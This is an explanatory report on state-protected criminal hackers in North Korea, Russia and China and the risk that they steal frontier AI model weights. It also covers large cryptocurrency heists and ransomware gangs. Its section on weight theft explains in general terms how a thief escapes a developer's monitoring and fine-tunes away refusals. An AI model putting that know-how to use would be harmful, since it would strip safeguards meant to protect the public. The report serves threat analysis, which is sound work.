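# State-criminal hackers, stolen frontier AI models and the limits of deterring states

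## What are state-criminal hackers, and why do they complicate the problem of stolen AI models?

State-criminal hackers are people or groups who commit crimes for money while a state employs, hires or shelters them. The main examples come from North Korea, Russia and China. North Korean government units steal money for the government. Russia lets ransomware gangs, which use malicious software to lock or steal victims' data and demand payment, operate from its territory. The Chinese government buys hacking from private companies, some of which also sell to other customers. A hacker's protecting state is the government that employs, hires or shelters them and keeps them out of foreign courts.

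These hackers complicate the problem because a group with a state's resources or protection and a criminal's aims may be both able to steal a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and hard to deter from misusing it. Governments with strong intelligence services could steal such a model, but they have trade, territory and diplomatic relations to lose, so fear of retaliation should keep them from using it in the most destructive ways. Ordinary criminals have less to lose and are harder to threaten, but they lack the skill and money to steal the model. If both claims hold, the worst misuse by either of these two groups looks unlikely.

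*Why Steal Model Weights?*, by Banerjee, comes close to this argument in a short list of motives for theft. Banerjee thinks a government would probably not publish a stolen model, because revealing the theft would hurt its relations with other countries. Banerjee also thinks weaker attackers are very unlikely to succeed, and would be less worrying than governments even if they did. The list covers governments, ideologically driven hackers and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, but not criminal groups that a government protects.

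The evidence that governments could carry out such a theft is strong. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a routine software update that reached 18,000 organisations, then chose more than 200 of them to exploit, including the Pentagon and Microsoft. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at the US institute RAND, recounted the case to Rodriguez and Harris in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). AI companies do not appear to be better defended than those victims. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), the two leading US developers are not sufficiently protected against sophisticated state-backed attacks.

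Criminals may not be shut out. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies sit at or just below the RAND security level that stops crime syndicates but not government hackers. A company just below that level cannot count on stopping a well-funded syndicate. Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems, though Anthropic's own August risk report said its safeguards do not cover state attackers with novel techniques.

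The evidence that governments hold back is thin. Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, suggests that Russia may have used destructive cyberattacks only rarely because deterrence works against the gravest ones. This is a reviewer's conjecture from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Chatham House (2026) describes Russia as using non-state and semi-state hackers to keep up pressure below the threshold of conventional war while preserving deniability. These accounts are compatible because a government can avoid catastrophic attacks and still permit a great deal of crime.

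### What a thief gains from the weights

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without going through its developer.

Nearly all the expensive work of building a model goes into producing its weights. In his 2024 interview, Nevo cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and said costs were rising fast. Running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would still need some computing power, some expertise and perhaps details of the model's design, but Nevo considered these minor next to the cost of training.

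Theft also removes the developer's controls. Customers of a hosted model never hold the weights. They send requests to computers that the developer controls and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore inspect requests, close the account of someone who is planning a crime, and change the model overnight if a weakness appears. A thief who runs a copy on separate machines sends the developer no requests and needs no account.

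Refusals fail for a different reason, which is that the thief can remove them. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and that training is part of the weights, so a stolen copy will at first decline them too. But the thief can fine-tune the copy, giving it a further, much shorter round of training on examples of compliance. After someone leaked Meta's Llama model in 2023, researchers learned how easy it is to remove such guardrails, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris. The developer cannot repair or recall the altered copy.

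Weight theft means copying the weights against the developer's will, by breaking into its network or with an insider's help. The Llama leak barely counts as theft, because Meta was already giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it. Nevo knew of one other case, in 2024, when a client's employee uploaded a model that the French company Mistral had shared rather freely. Neither company had guarded its weights closely, so these leaks are weak evidence of how hard a determined theft would be.

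Hackers have other ways to use advanced AI, and each leaves the developer with a different amount of control.

The simplest way for a hacker to misuse a frontier model is through an ordinary account on a hosted service. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) listed cyberattacks, scams and the generation of child sexual abuse material among the common forms of misuse. Toner said that US developers monitor for misuse in several layers, with "mixed success", and have to weigh prevention against easy access for everyone else. These controls miss some misuse, but a hacker who uses a hosted model is still subject to them.

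Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of its abilities without taking its weights. The technique has ordinary research uses, but in September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using it aggressively against US frontier models. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew. Distillers have to query the original model, which gives its developer a chance to notice and block them, but the developer has no control over the new model once it exists.

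Criminals don't need to steal open-weight models, because their makers let anyone download the weights. These models are easier to manipulate and can lack oversight, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A criminal who downloads one has most of the freedom of someone who steals a closed model, but the model is less capable. Banerjee concludes that if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, stolen frontier weights are worth little extra. Their added value is limited to what the best closed models can do that open-weight models can't yet do, which may be very little for some crimes.

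### Three arrangements between states and hackers

The labels state-run, tolerated and contracted describe who does the hacking and what the government contributes. State-run hackers are government personnel, and the proceeds go to the government. Tolerated hackers are criminals who choose their own victims and keep the money. The authorities leave them alone while they remain useful, a practice that the security company Recorded Future calls controlled impunity. Contracted hackers work for private companies that have government agencies as customers. One example is i-Soon, a Chinese firm whose internal files leaked in 2024.

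Two older schemes grade these relationships more finely. One is the ten-step spectrum of state responsibility that Healey (2012) proposed in *Beyond Attribution*. He objected to "attribution fixation", his term for the belief that nobody can judge which nation was behind an attack until technicians have traced the attacking machines. Such tracing rarely succeeds. Healey argued that policymakers often need to know who is to blame more than who carried out the attack, and that they can hold a nation responsible for major attacks that come from its territory or its citizens.

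| Step | What the government does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but is unable to stop it |
| State-ignored | Knows about the attack and takes no official action |
| State-encouraged | Encourages outsiders, who control the attack themselves |
| State-shaped | Gives those outsiders some support |
| State-coordinated | Suggests operational details to them |
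| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of members of its own cyber forces, who attack |
| State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together |

North Korea's thefts belong at "state-executed", and a Chinese company doing a job for a government customer belongs at "state-ordered". Russian ransomware gangs are harder to place. "State-ignored" suits many of them, but a gang that does an occasional favour for an intelligence officer belongs further down the table. The category can determine whether an operation counts as state-backed. The European think tank interface, for example, applies that label only from "state-encouraged" onwards, so it excludes a gang that the authorities merely ignore, although such a gang enjoys much the same safety from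 arrest as a state-backed one.

Tim Maurer, a scholar of cyber conflict, sorted the relationships into three types. More than 30 countries were pursuing offensive cyber capabilities by the time of Maurer (2018), in *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies*, and many relied on proxies, meaning hackers outside the intelligence services. Weber, reviewing Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries*, sets out the types:

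- Delegation: the government hands a task to a proxy and keeps effective control over it. US defence contractors are an example.
- Orchestration: the government gives money or logistical help to a group that shares its ideology and goals. Syria's government did this with the Syrian Electronic Army.
- Sanctioning: the government knows what the hackers are doing and looks away, and its inaction makes their work possible. The word here means passive toleration and has nothing to do with economic sanctions.

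Sanctioning closely matches the tolerated arrangement. Maurer found it to be the usual pattern in the former Soviet Union, which had many skilled programmers, few good jobs for them and weak policing. The authorities there tolerated crime as long as the victims were abroad. Delegation matches the contracted arrangement. By Maurer's account, China moved from toleration under Jiang Zemin to orchestration under Hu Jintao and then, from 2013, to delegation under Xi Jinping. North Korea's units fall outside the scheme because the government does the stealing itself instead of using a proxy.

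### Where the division blurs

Real groups move between these categories. Chatham House found that Russian hackers may change roles depending on the target or the political moment, and that some occupy several positions at once. A criminal group may run ransomware for profit while also carrying out politically motivated disruption, and state hacking units may pass parts of a campaign to criminal subcontractors. Groups also split, merge and rename themselves, sometimes to confuse investigators. Public evidence more often shows that a group's actions suit the government than it shows that the government ordered them. The Atlantic Council similarly objects to the word "proxy" because it suggests a chain of command that does not always exist.

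Contractors can also fall into more than one category. A company that hacks a ministry for a government client and later sells access to a different victim for its own profit is under contract in the first operation and, if the authorities do nothing, a tolerated criminal in the second. Iran does not fit neatly into any of the three arrangements because, according to Maurer, its government has since 2012 coordinated and paid students who had earlier hacked on their own. It therefore makes more sense to classify individual operations than countries or groups.

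### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening a punishment, such as sanctions, criminal charges or a counterattack. It works only if the target believes the threat and wants to avoid the punishment. It also depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and which state, if any, is responsible for it.

Deterrence by denial means preventing an act by making it unlikely to succeed or benefit the attacker, for example by improving security at an AI company. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that no defence is perfect, but that each improvement raises the resources an attacker needs and so reduces the number of organisations able to attack.

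The reassuring argument relies on the threat of punishment to restrain governments and on denial, meaning defences that make theft too difficult, to stop criminals. State help weakens denial, because defences built to keep out a crime syndicate may not keep out one that can use a government's tools or staff. Protection from arrest is an advantage even without those resources, and RAND's ranking of attackers lists legal cover among the things that leading state operations may have.

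Punishing a state for hacking is difficult when its legal responsibility is unclear. International law treats the acts of a state organ as the state's own, and Chatham House names North Korea's Bureau 121, a hacking unit within the country's military intelligence service, as one such organ. A hired company's acts may also count as the state's, but that depends on the terms of its contract and may be hard to prove. The legal thresholds are high for proxies with looser ties, and governments are reluctant to invoke international law over hacking anyway. Healey's approach avoids part of this difficulty, because a government can blame another state, expel its diplomats or impose sanctions without first proving legal responsibility.

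Even then, pressure can reach the hackers only through the state that protects them, so its effect depends on that state's deterrability, meaning how far its choices change in response to a credible threat. Maurer expected heavy consequences to make governments control their proxies more tightly. If the consequences became only slightly worse, he thought, the hackers would probably spend more time and money on hiding their tracks.

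## How does North Korea use hacking to raise money?

North Korea's state-run hackers mainly steal cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send to each other without a bank. They also extort victims with ransomware, and the government sends workers to take jobs at foreign companies under false names. Foreign pressure may persuade a government to hand over some criminals who work for themselves, but North Korea would lose its own income by handing over its hackers.

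In the largest known theft, on 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. An exchange is a company where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. The FBI holds North Korea responsible, and North Korea denies it.

### The units behind the thefts

Much of the public detail about these units comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan. It tracks violations of UN sanctions on North Korea (officially the DPRK) now that the UN's own panel of experts has disbanded. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rates the team's work among the most comprehensive overviews of North Korean hacking. However, the members all support the sanctions, and outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind many of their findings.

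According to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), most of North Korea's hacking expertise is in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence service. The bureau has at least seven hacking groups. Four belong to the 110 Research Institute, which concentrates on raising money. The 63 Research Center mainly spies on foreign officials, journalists and researchers. Office 970 steals military and nuclear technology and has attacked hospitals with ransomware.

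News reports often use "Lazarus Group" for almost any North Korean hackers. The MSMT reserves the name for the four groups in the 110 Research Institute: TraderTraitor, CryptoCore, Citrine Sleet and Temp.Hermit. Investigators and security companies invented these labels, so one group can have several. TraderTraitor is also called Jade Sleet and UNC4899. Japan's National Police Agency also treats TraderTraitor as part of Lazarus in its *Alert*, a joint warning with two US agencies.

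The MSMT credits TraderTraitor with about $2.58 billion of the $2.84 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korea stole between January 2024 and September 2025. One member government believes that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, probably has a direct line to the bureau's hacking units for important operations. The MSMT also judges that the country's hackers are approaching those of China and Russia in sophistication and are willing to take large risks. If that is right, North Korea already combines a government's skill with a criminal's purpose. The reassuring argument about stolen AI models depends on the two staying separate.

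### From bank transfers to cryptocurrency

North Korea's hackers first became known as thieves for robbing banks. In 2016 the North Korean group Temp.Hermit stole $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh. Around that time North Korean units were breaking into banks and abusing SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to send each other payment instructions.

The bureau then formed a specialised team to steal cryptocurrency, and this team later became TraderTraitor and CryptoCore. According to the MSMT, the bureau made the change because, by about 2017, North Korea's economy was getting worse and sanctions were tightening, while the cryptocurrency industry was growing quickly and had weak regulation and security.

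The thefts grew as well. TraderTraitor took $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in May 2024 and about $1.46 billion from the Dubai exchange Bybit in February 2025. The Bybit theft was more than four times as large as DMM Bitcoin's and about 18 times as large as the one in Bangladesh.

Both of the earlier exchange thefts began at a supplier. Exchanges keep some cryptocurrency in hot wallets, which are online, and some in cold wallets, which stay offline except when money moves. Many exchanges hire outside companies to store the secret keys that authorise transfers or to provide the software for approving them. This adds a layer of protection, but it also lets a thief get around an exchange's defences by breaking into the supplier.

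The hackers reached DMM Bitcoin through its supplier, Ginco. A hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn persuaded a Ginco employee to open malicious files disguised as a pre-interview test. A few months later, the hackers used their access to alter DMM Bitcoin's transfer requests so that the money went to them. DMM Bitcoin announced in December 2024 that it would close.

Bybit had kept the stolen money in a cold wallet, and several people had to approve each transfer using software from Safe{Wallet}. In early February 2025 the hackers contacted one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers, probably posing as recruiters again, and sent another fake test. They used the developer's computer to get into Safe{Wallet}'s Amazon cloud account, where they changed the code that controlled what Bybit's staff saw on screen. On 21 February the staff approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, which gave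 the hackers control of the cold wallet.

North Korean hackers keep using fake job offers because the offers work even on people who know about security. IC3's *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks*, an FBI warning from September 2024, describes the approaches as highly tailored, difficult to detect and often successful against technically skilled victims. According to the MSMT, CryptoCore alone contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies in over a dozen countries in 2024.

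### The Binance theft

Binance published an incident report on 3 November 2026 that traces the break-in to June. According to Constantin's summary of the report, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), an engineer on the company's wallet team found a developer tool through a search engine and downloaded a tampered copy. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the hackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

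They then approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. In September, someone posing as a project director at a non-existent company wrote to the engineer on a recruitment platform. After several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the hackers sent a coding test containing malware. Binance's security software missed it, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026).

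On 20 October the hackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems that two wallet developers used. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. A signature is the cryptographic approval that a cryptocurrency network requires before it moves money. Once the hackers could make Binance's own service sign their transfers, the networks accepted them as genuine.

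The transfers took minutes. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* gives a timeline from TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions. The hackers tested their code on one wallet and began the theft about four hours later. Between 8:05 and 8:09 p.m. they emptied five hot wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. At 8:20 p.m. they took over a Bitcoin wallet and sent themselves 18,270 bitcoin from it.

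The account of the break-in comes from Binance, the victim, and may still change. The company at first blamed a single engineer's laptop, then found other points of entry. Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers' tools had destroyed themselves and many of their traces (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

Published totals for the theft differ a little. The FBI says "more than $6 billion", while Binance says the attack affected about $6.34 billion, which most news reports round to $6.3 billion. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* gives $6.7 billion without explaining the figure. The dollar value of the same coins can change within days as cryptocurrency prices move, but $6.3 billion fits both Binance's count and the FBI's minimum.

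### How stolen coins become money for the state

Cryptocurrencies run on blockchains, which are public records of every transfer. Anyone can follow stolen coins from one address to the next, and an exchange that receives them can freeze them. Thieves therefore have to move the coins quickly and disguise where they came from before converting them to ordinary currency.

After the Binance theft, the FBI saw the hackers convert most of the money into ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. It expected them to use decentralised finance next, meaning automated services that swap one cryptocurrency for another. Several platforms argued they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions. Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains. The launderers moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds.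 Elliptic's co-founder thought the launderers had automated the process and were supervising it.

US prosecutors said that two weeks after the Binance theft, the hackers were still using exchanges, bridges (services that move value between blockchains) and mixers (services that pool many users' coins to hide who owned which) (Greig, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, 2026). By 23 November, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

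For the last step, North Korea relies heavily on dealers in China who buy cryptocurrency directly from the seller. The MSMT found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or IT work. It also reported that North Korea had turned all the money from the Bybit theft into ordinary currency by September 2025, seven months after the theft.

Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands its stolen coins to Chinese launderers almost immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that someone will freeze the coins. North Korea would receive less than the reported value of a theft, but it might lose nothing if the coins were later frozen.

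North Korea can spend some of the money without converting it into ordinary currency. Its officials have used stablecoins in deals involving military equipment and copper. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. North Koreans abroad and foreign helpers in countries including Russia, Cambodia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates handle other parts of the trade.

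### How much North Korea steals

The MSMT bases its totals on a list of individual thefts that it compiled with the companies Chainalysis and Mandiant. It includes only thefts it can attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so its totals are minimums. For 2024, it lists 31 thefts worth $1.19 billion, about 50% more than in 2023. For the first nine months of 2025, it lists only nine, worth $1.65 billion, and the Bybit theft accounts for almost 90% of that sum.

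In January 2026 the US State Department said that North Korea had stolen another $400 million since the MSMT's report came out in October. That brought the total for 2025 to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Chainalysis counts $2.02 billion for 2025, but its close agreement with the State Department's figure is weak confirmation because Chainalysis also supplied data to the MSMT.

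| Period | Amount stolen | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | MSMT | 31 thefts attributed with high certainty |
| January to September 2025 | $1.65 billion | MSMT | Nine thefts, including Bybit |
| 2025 | More than $2 billion | US State Department, in Global Sanctions | The MSMT's total and later thefts |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Chainalysis | Thefts that the company links to North Korea |
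| All years up to December 2025 | $6.75 billion | Chainalysis | Running total, without the thefts of 2026 |
| 2021 to 2026 | More than $13 billion | Chainalysis, in Greig | Suspected North Korean thefts, including Binance |

The theft from Binance accounts for nearly half of the $13 billion. Chainalysis also found that the average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, although one enormous theft greatly raises the latest average. Other large thefts in 2026 include nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April, which the FBI attributes to TraderTraitor, and more than $387 million from Bitget, which the company itself blamed on North Korea.

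Estimates differ mainly because analysts demand different amounts of evidence before they blame North Korea. Analysts must also decide whether to count money that the thieves returned. Even a single count can contain conflicting claims. In its list of thefts, the MSMT attributes the $55 million stolen from the exchange BTCTurk to TraderTraitor, but elsewhere it cites a private company that blames North Korean IT workers. It also says CryptoCore stole at least $33.5 million from January 2024 to May 2025, but the thefts it lists for the group in those months total about $82 million.

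Investigators can link thefts by tracing stolen coins on a blockchain. If coins from two thefts reach the same address, or pass through the same unusual series of services, the same people probably handled both. But the blockchain doesn't record who owns an address or who ordered a theft. Barnhart warns that people who think they are watching North Korea move its coins are often watching Chinese launderers.

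Investigators therefore need other evidence, such as malware, servers and intelligence. In the Bybit case, for example, a member government of the MSMT reported that someone from TraderTraitor had gathered information about Safe{Wallet} that month and examined the address that the group later robbed.

The public evidence that North Korea robbed Binance so far consists mainly of the FBI's assertion, the pattern of laundering and similarities to earlier thefts. According to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026), the FBI named TraderTraitor two days after the attack and said the same group had robbed Bybit. Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called the accusation a "grave political provocation". The fake interviews fit TraderTraitor's usual methods well, but other criminals could copy those methods.

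### Workers under false names

North Korea also earns money by having its citizens do ordinary programming work for foreign companies that do not know whom they have hired. The workers apply for remote jobs under false identities and collect their pay through other people's accounts. People in countries including Japan, Ukraine and the United States help them find the jobs and send the money on.

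The MSMT found teams of these workers in at least eight countries between January 2024 and September 2025. Most, 1,000 to 1,500, were in China, and others worked from North Korea. UN resolutions forbid the practice and required all countries to send North Korean workers home by December 2019.

The IT workers are part of a wider export of labour. Before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the MSMT governments notified 35 countries about North Korean labourers in their jurisdictions. Russia's part in this trade is growing. The earlier MSMT investigation found that North Korea planned to send 40,000 labourers there, including several IT teams. According to Sokolin's *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals* (2026), the United States sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians over IT worker schemes in October 2026.

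A programmer hired under a false name can also steal from the employer. In the MSMT's list, IT workers account for about $23 million of thefts from January 2024 to September 2025, less than 1% of the total. The sum is small partly because the list omits their largest theft, in March 2024, when a developer who was probably North Korean used inside access to take $62.5 million from Munchables, a blockchain game.

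The Munchables thieves then could not get the money out. Some services for moving it to another blockchain accepted only tiny amounts at a time, and the official one imposed a 14-day wait. The thieves returned the money the next day. The MSMT concludes that they knew more about writing code than about laundering money. TraderTraitor does have laundering expertise, and the MSMT finds that IT workers and hackers increasingly collaborate and share methods.

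### Work with ransomware gangs

North Korean units have run their own ransomware attacks. In 2021 and 2022 Andariel, the group in Office 970, attacked five US hospitals and medical providers with ransomware called Maui. The attacks locked staff out of patient records and other systems and forced the providers to limit services and cancel appointments.

More recently, some units appear to have worked with criminal gangs. The MSMT reports collaboration with Russian-speaking cybercriminals, and sales of stolen data and exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws). In 2024 the US security company Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that Andariel was cooperating with a ransomware gang called Play. It could not tell whether the North Koreans had joined the gang's operation or only sold it access to a victim's network. In 2025 Microsoft reported that another North Korean group,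 Moonstone Sleet, had begun using Qilin, ransomware that a Russian-speaking gang rents out to other hackers.

These cases look like business deals and are not evidence that the Russian and North Korean governments arranged anything. They do show that a state-run unit can buy from or sell to criminals whom another government tolerates. The unit benefits by getting working ransomware without writing its own.

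### Do the thefts pay for weapons?

US officials regularly say that the stolen money funds North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. The MSMT's evidence supports this in general terms, more strongly for the IT workers than for the cryptocurrency thefts.

Some of the North Korean organisations that earn money through IT workers also build or equip the country's weapons. A bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees the nuclear and missile programmes, runs more IT worker companies than any other body. The ministry that manages the nuclear weapons programme from day to day also runs IT teams. One company, Ryugyong, sent IT workers to China while buying materials there for weapons programmes, including drone parts.

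The intelligence service carries out the big cryptocurrency thefts, so their link to the weapons programmes is less direct. The MSMT reports that North Korea uses laundered cryptocurrency both to buy goods and to fund the weapons programmes, and the stablecoin deals for military equipment and copper show how such purchases can work. None of this evidence traces money from a particular theft to a particular missile, but that may not be necessary, because stolen money spent on other things can free the same amount for weapons. The thefts therefore very likely help to pay for weapons, but this reasoning cannot establish how much of the stolen money goes to them.

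The MSMT estimates that the thefts brought in about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024, which implies a total of roughly $3.6 billion from all sources. The estimate is based on the coins' value when they were stolen and ignores losses in laundering, so the true share was probably lower. The share was also lower than in 2023, even though the hackers stole more in 2024, because North Korea was earning so much from selling arms to Russia and trading with it.

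Binance could change that balance. If the thieves can't reach $2.9 billion of the $6.3 billion, they have about $3.4 billion left before paying the launderers, which is nearly as much as all the foreign currency North Korea earned in 2024.

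## What protection does Russia give ransomware gangs?

Russian ransomware gangs keep the money they extort, unlike North Korea's hackers, who steal for their government. But some gangs give information to Russia's intelligence services or attack targets for them, and individual officers take bribes. In return, the gangs can usually expect the police to leave them alone. Justin Sherman's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (DFRLab, 2024) cites an estimate that hackers linked to Russia took 74% of the world's ransomware revenue in 2021.

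### How a ransomware business works

Most large ransomware gangs rent out their software to affiliates, who use it to attack companies and share each ransom with the developers. The developers also run the websites where the gang negotiates with victims and publishes the data of those who refuse to pay.

Affiliates can buy a way into a victim's network from access sellers, who specialise in breaking in. Other suppliers run loaders, which are programs that install further malware on an infected computer. Others rent out servers and ignore complaints about how customers use them. Launderers turn the ransom, which victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, into money the gang can spend.

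The developers set rules for their affiliates. According to Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), some require newcomers to deposit about $5,000, and many close affiliates' accounts after a month of inactivity. Some set a minimum ransom of $50,000 or forbid a second attack on the same victim. Qilin, whose ransomware a North Korean group has used, offers affiliates a legal service that estimates how much lawsuits over the stolen data could cost a victim.

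This division of work lets a government arrest some of the people involved and spare others. It also makes ransomware hard to eliminate, because new gangs can reuse old software. Recorded Future counted 236 new ransomware variants in the first nine months of 2025, most of them built from leaked code.

### The unwritten bargain

Sherman describes an unspoken "social contract" under which hackers are expected to aim mainly at foreign targets, avoid undermining the Kremlin's foreign policy and help when officials ask. Outsiders can only infer these terms from how gangs and officials behave.

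The ban on Russian victims is the easiest to see because developers build it into their software. Most Russian malware avoids computers set to Russian. Gangs also commonly forbid attacks on the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. Since May 2024, Recorded Future has seen ransomware operators extend the ban to the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. The company thinks they want to avoid embarrassing Russia in front of friendly governments. But it also found 100 Indian victims on extortion websites in 2024, more than for any other Asian country. Many attackers therefore either had no such rule or ignored it.

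Requests for help often come from the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 2.0*, published in 2023, cites a Russian hacker's account that the FSB's information security centre had few technical staff and often brought in outsiders. In 2017 the United States charged two FSB officers with paying criminals to break into Yahoo and millions of email accounts.

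Russia does not extradite its citizens, but they lose this protection when they travel abroad. The United States had three Russians extradited on cybercrime charges between June and early September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). In August, Russian media reported that a US court had sentenced the creator of the Ransom Cartel ransomware to 16 years. He had fled Spain but never reached home, according to Antipov's *Сбежал из Испании, но не доехал до дома* (2026). Past service in the FSB may not protect hackers abroad either. Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee, was arrested in Thailand and faces up to 10 years in a US prison. Such arrests have become relatively rare, according to Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*.

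### Evil Corp and its family link to the FSB

The strongest evidence of a gang working for the Russian state concerns Evil Corp, which extorted about $300 million over more than a decade. The UK's National Crime Agency (2024), in *Evil Corp*, describes it as a family business based in Moscow. Maksim Yakubets led the gang, and his father, brother and cousins worked with him. The agency says that before 2019, Russia's intelligence services assigned Evil Corp cyberattacks and spying operations against NATO allies.

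Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, used to be a senior official in Vympel, a secretive FSB unit. The agency says Benderskiy introduced the gang to intelligence officials. After the United States sanctioned and charged members of Evil Corp in December 2019, he also gave its leaders security and made sure Russian authorities did not pursue them. The US Treasury reached a similar view and sanctioned Benderskiy in October 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s ‘Evil Corp’ Hackers Unmasked by Sweeping Sanctions* (2024).

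Sources outside government also support the family connection. Yapparova (2019) reported on the gang's relatives in Russian intelligence in *The FSB's personal hackers*, five years before the British agency did. Eckel, Krutov and Dobrynin point out in *U.S., British Authorities Publicly Link Ex-FSB Officer To Notorious Russian Ransomware Group* that Benderskiy's relationship to Yakubets was also public by 2019.

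Outsiders cannot check the claims about spying and protection in the same way. The National Crime Agency drew on police intelligence, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, company reports and public material, but it does not identify any operation that Evil Corp carried out for the intelligence services. Two governments with access to secret intelligence agree on the main points, which makes the claims credible. But the agency says the gang's ties "went far beyond the typical state-criminal relationship", so other gangs probably have less protection.

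### The Conti chats

Conti was a ransomware gang that grew out of Trickbot, an older criminal group. In February 2022 it publicly backed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and within days a leaker published its internal chats. These are valuable because the members were writing privately to each other.

Several senior Conti members discussed their contacts with Russian intelligence. One, known as Professor, supplied a list for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, to review. Professor also knew that contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, wanted information about COVID-19. In July 2020 Conti broke into Academi, a US military contractor formerly called Blackwater, and the Russian government seems to have received some of the files. The gang also reportedly targeted the investigative group Bellingcat for the FSB.

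Recorded Future calls this evidence of state tasking "anecdotal", and most of it has more than one explanation. Researchers can only guess that Professor's list contained earlier victims. Professor may have been an SVR informant or paid bribes to avoid arrest. Conti could have attacked Academi on orders or out of patriotism. The chats are good evidence that Conti's leaders believed they had friends in the intelligence services, but criminals may exaggerate their connections even to colleagues.

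Other evidence supports the belief in at least one case. German authorities identify Conti's leader as Vitalii Kovalev, a Russian who also led Trickbot. In leaked chats from another gang, Black Basta, a malware developer claimed that Kovalev had links to the FSB. The National Crime Agency says that Kovalev had a relationship with Russian intelligence but does not say what it involved.

### The Dark Covenant reports

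Recorded Future has examined the wider pattern in three reports. For Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021), its researchers looked at past cases, recent ransomware attacks and criminal websites. They sorted the ties into three kinds:

- Direct links connect a named hacker to a state institution. Dmitry Dokuchaev, for example, was a criminal hacker before the FSB recruited him and made him a major.
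- Indirect affiliations are cases where the state appears to use criminals' tools or people, but nobody has found the connection. One example is the likely use of a criminal botnet, GameOver Zeus, for espionage. A botnet is a network of infected computers under one operator's control.
- Tacit agreement covers crimes that suit the state and that it does nothing to stop.

The evidence for tacit agreement is the weakest, because a gang seeking profit could attack Russia's rivals without any understanding with the authorities. The researchers argue that Russia's surveillance lets the government see much of what the gangs do and shut them down if it wishes. This is plausible, but they infer it from the state's general abilities, not from a case in which officials watched a gang and chose to spare it.

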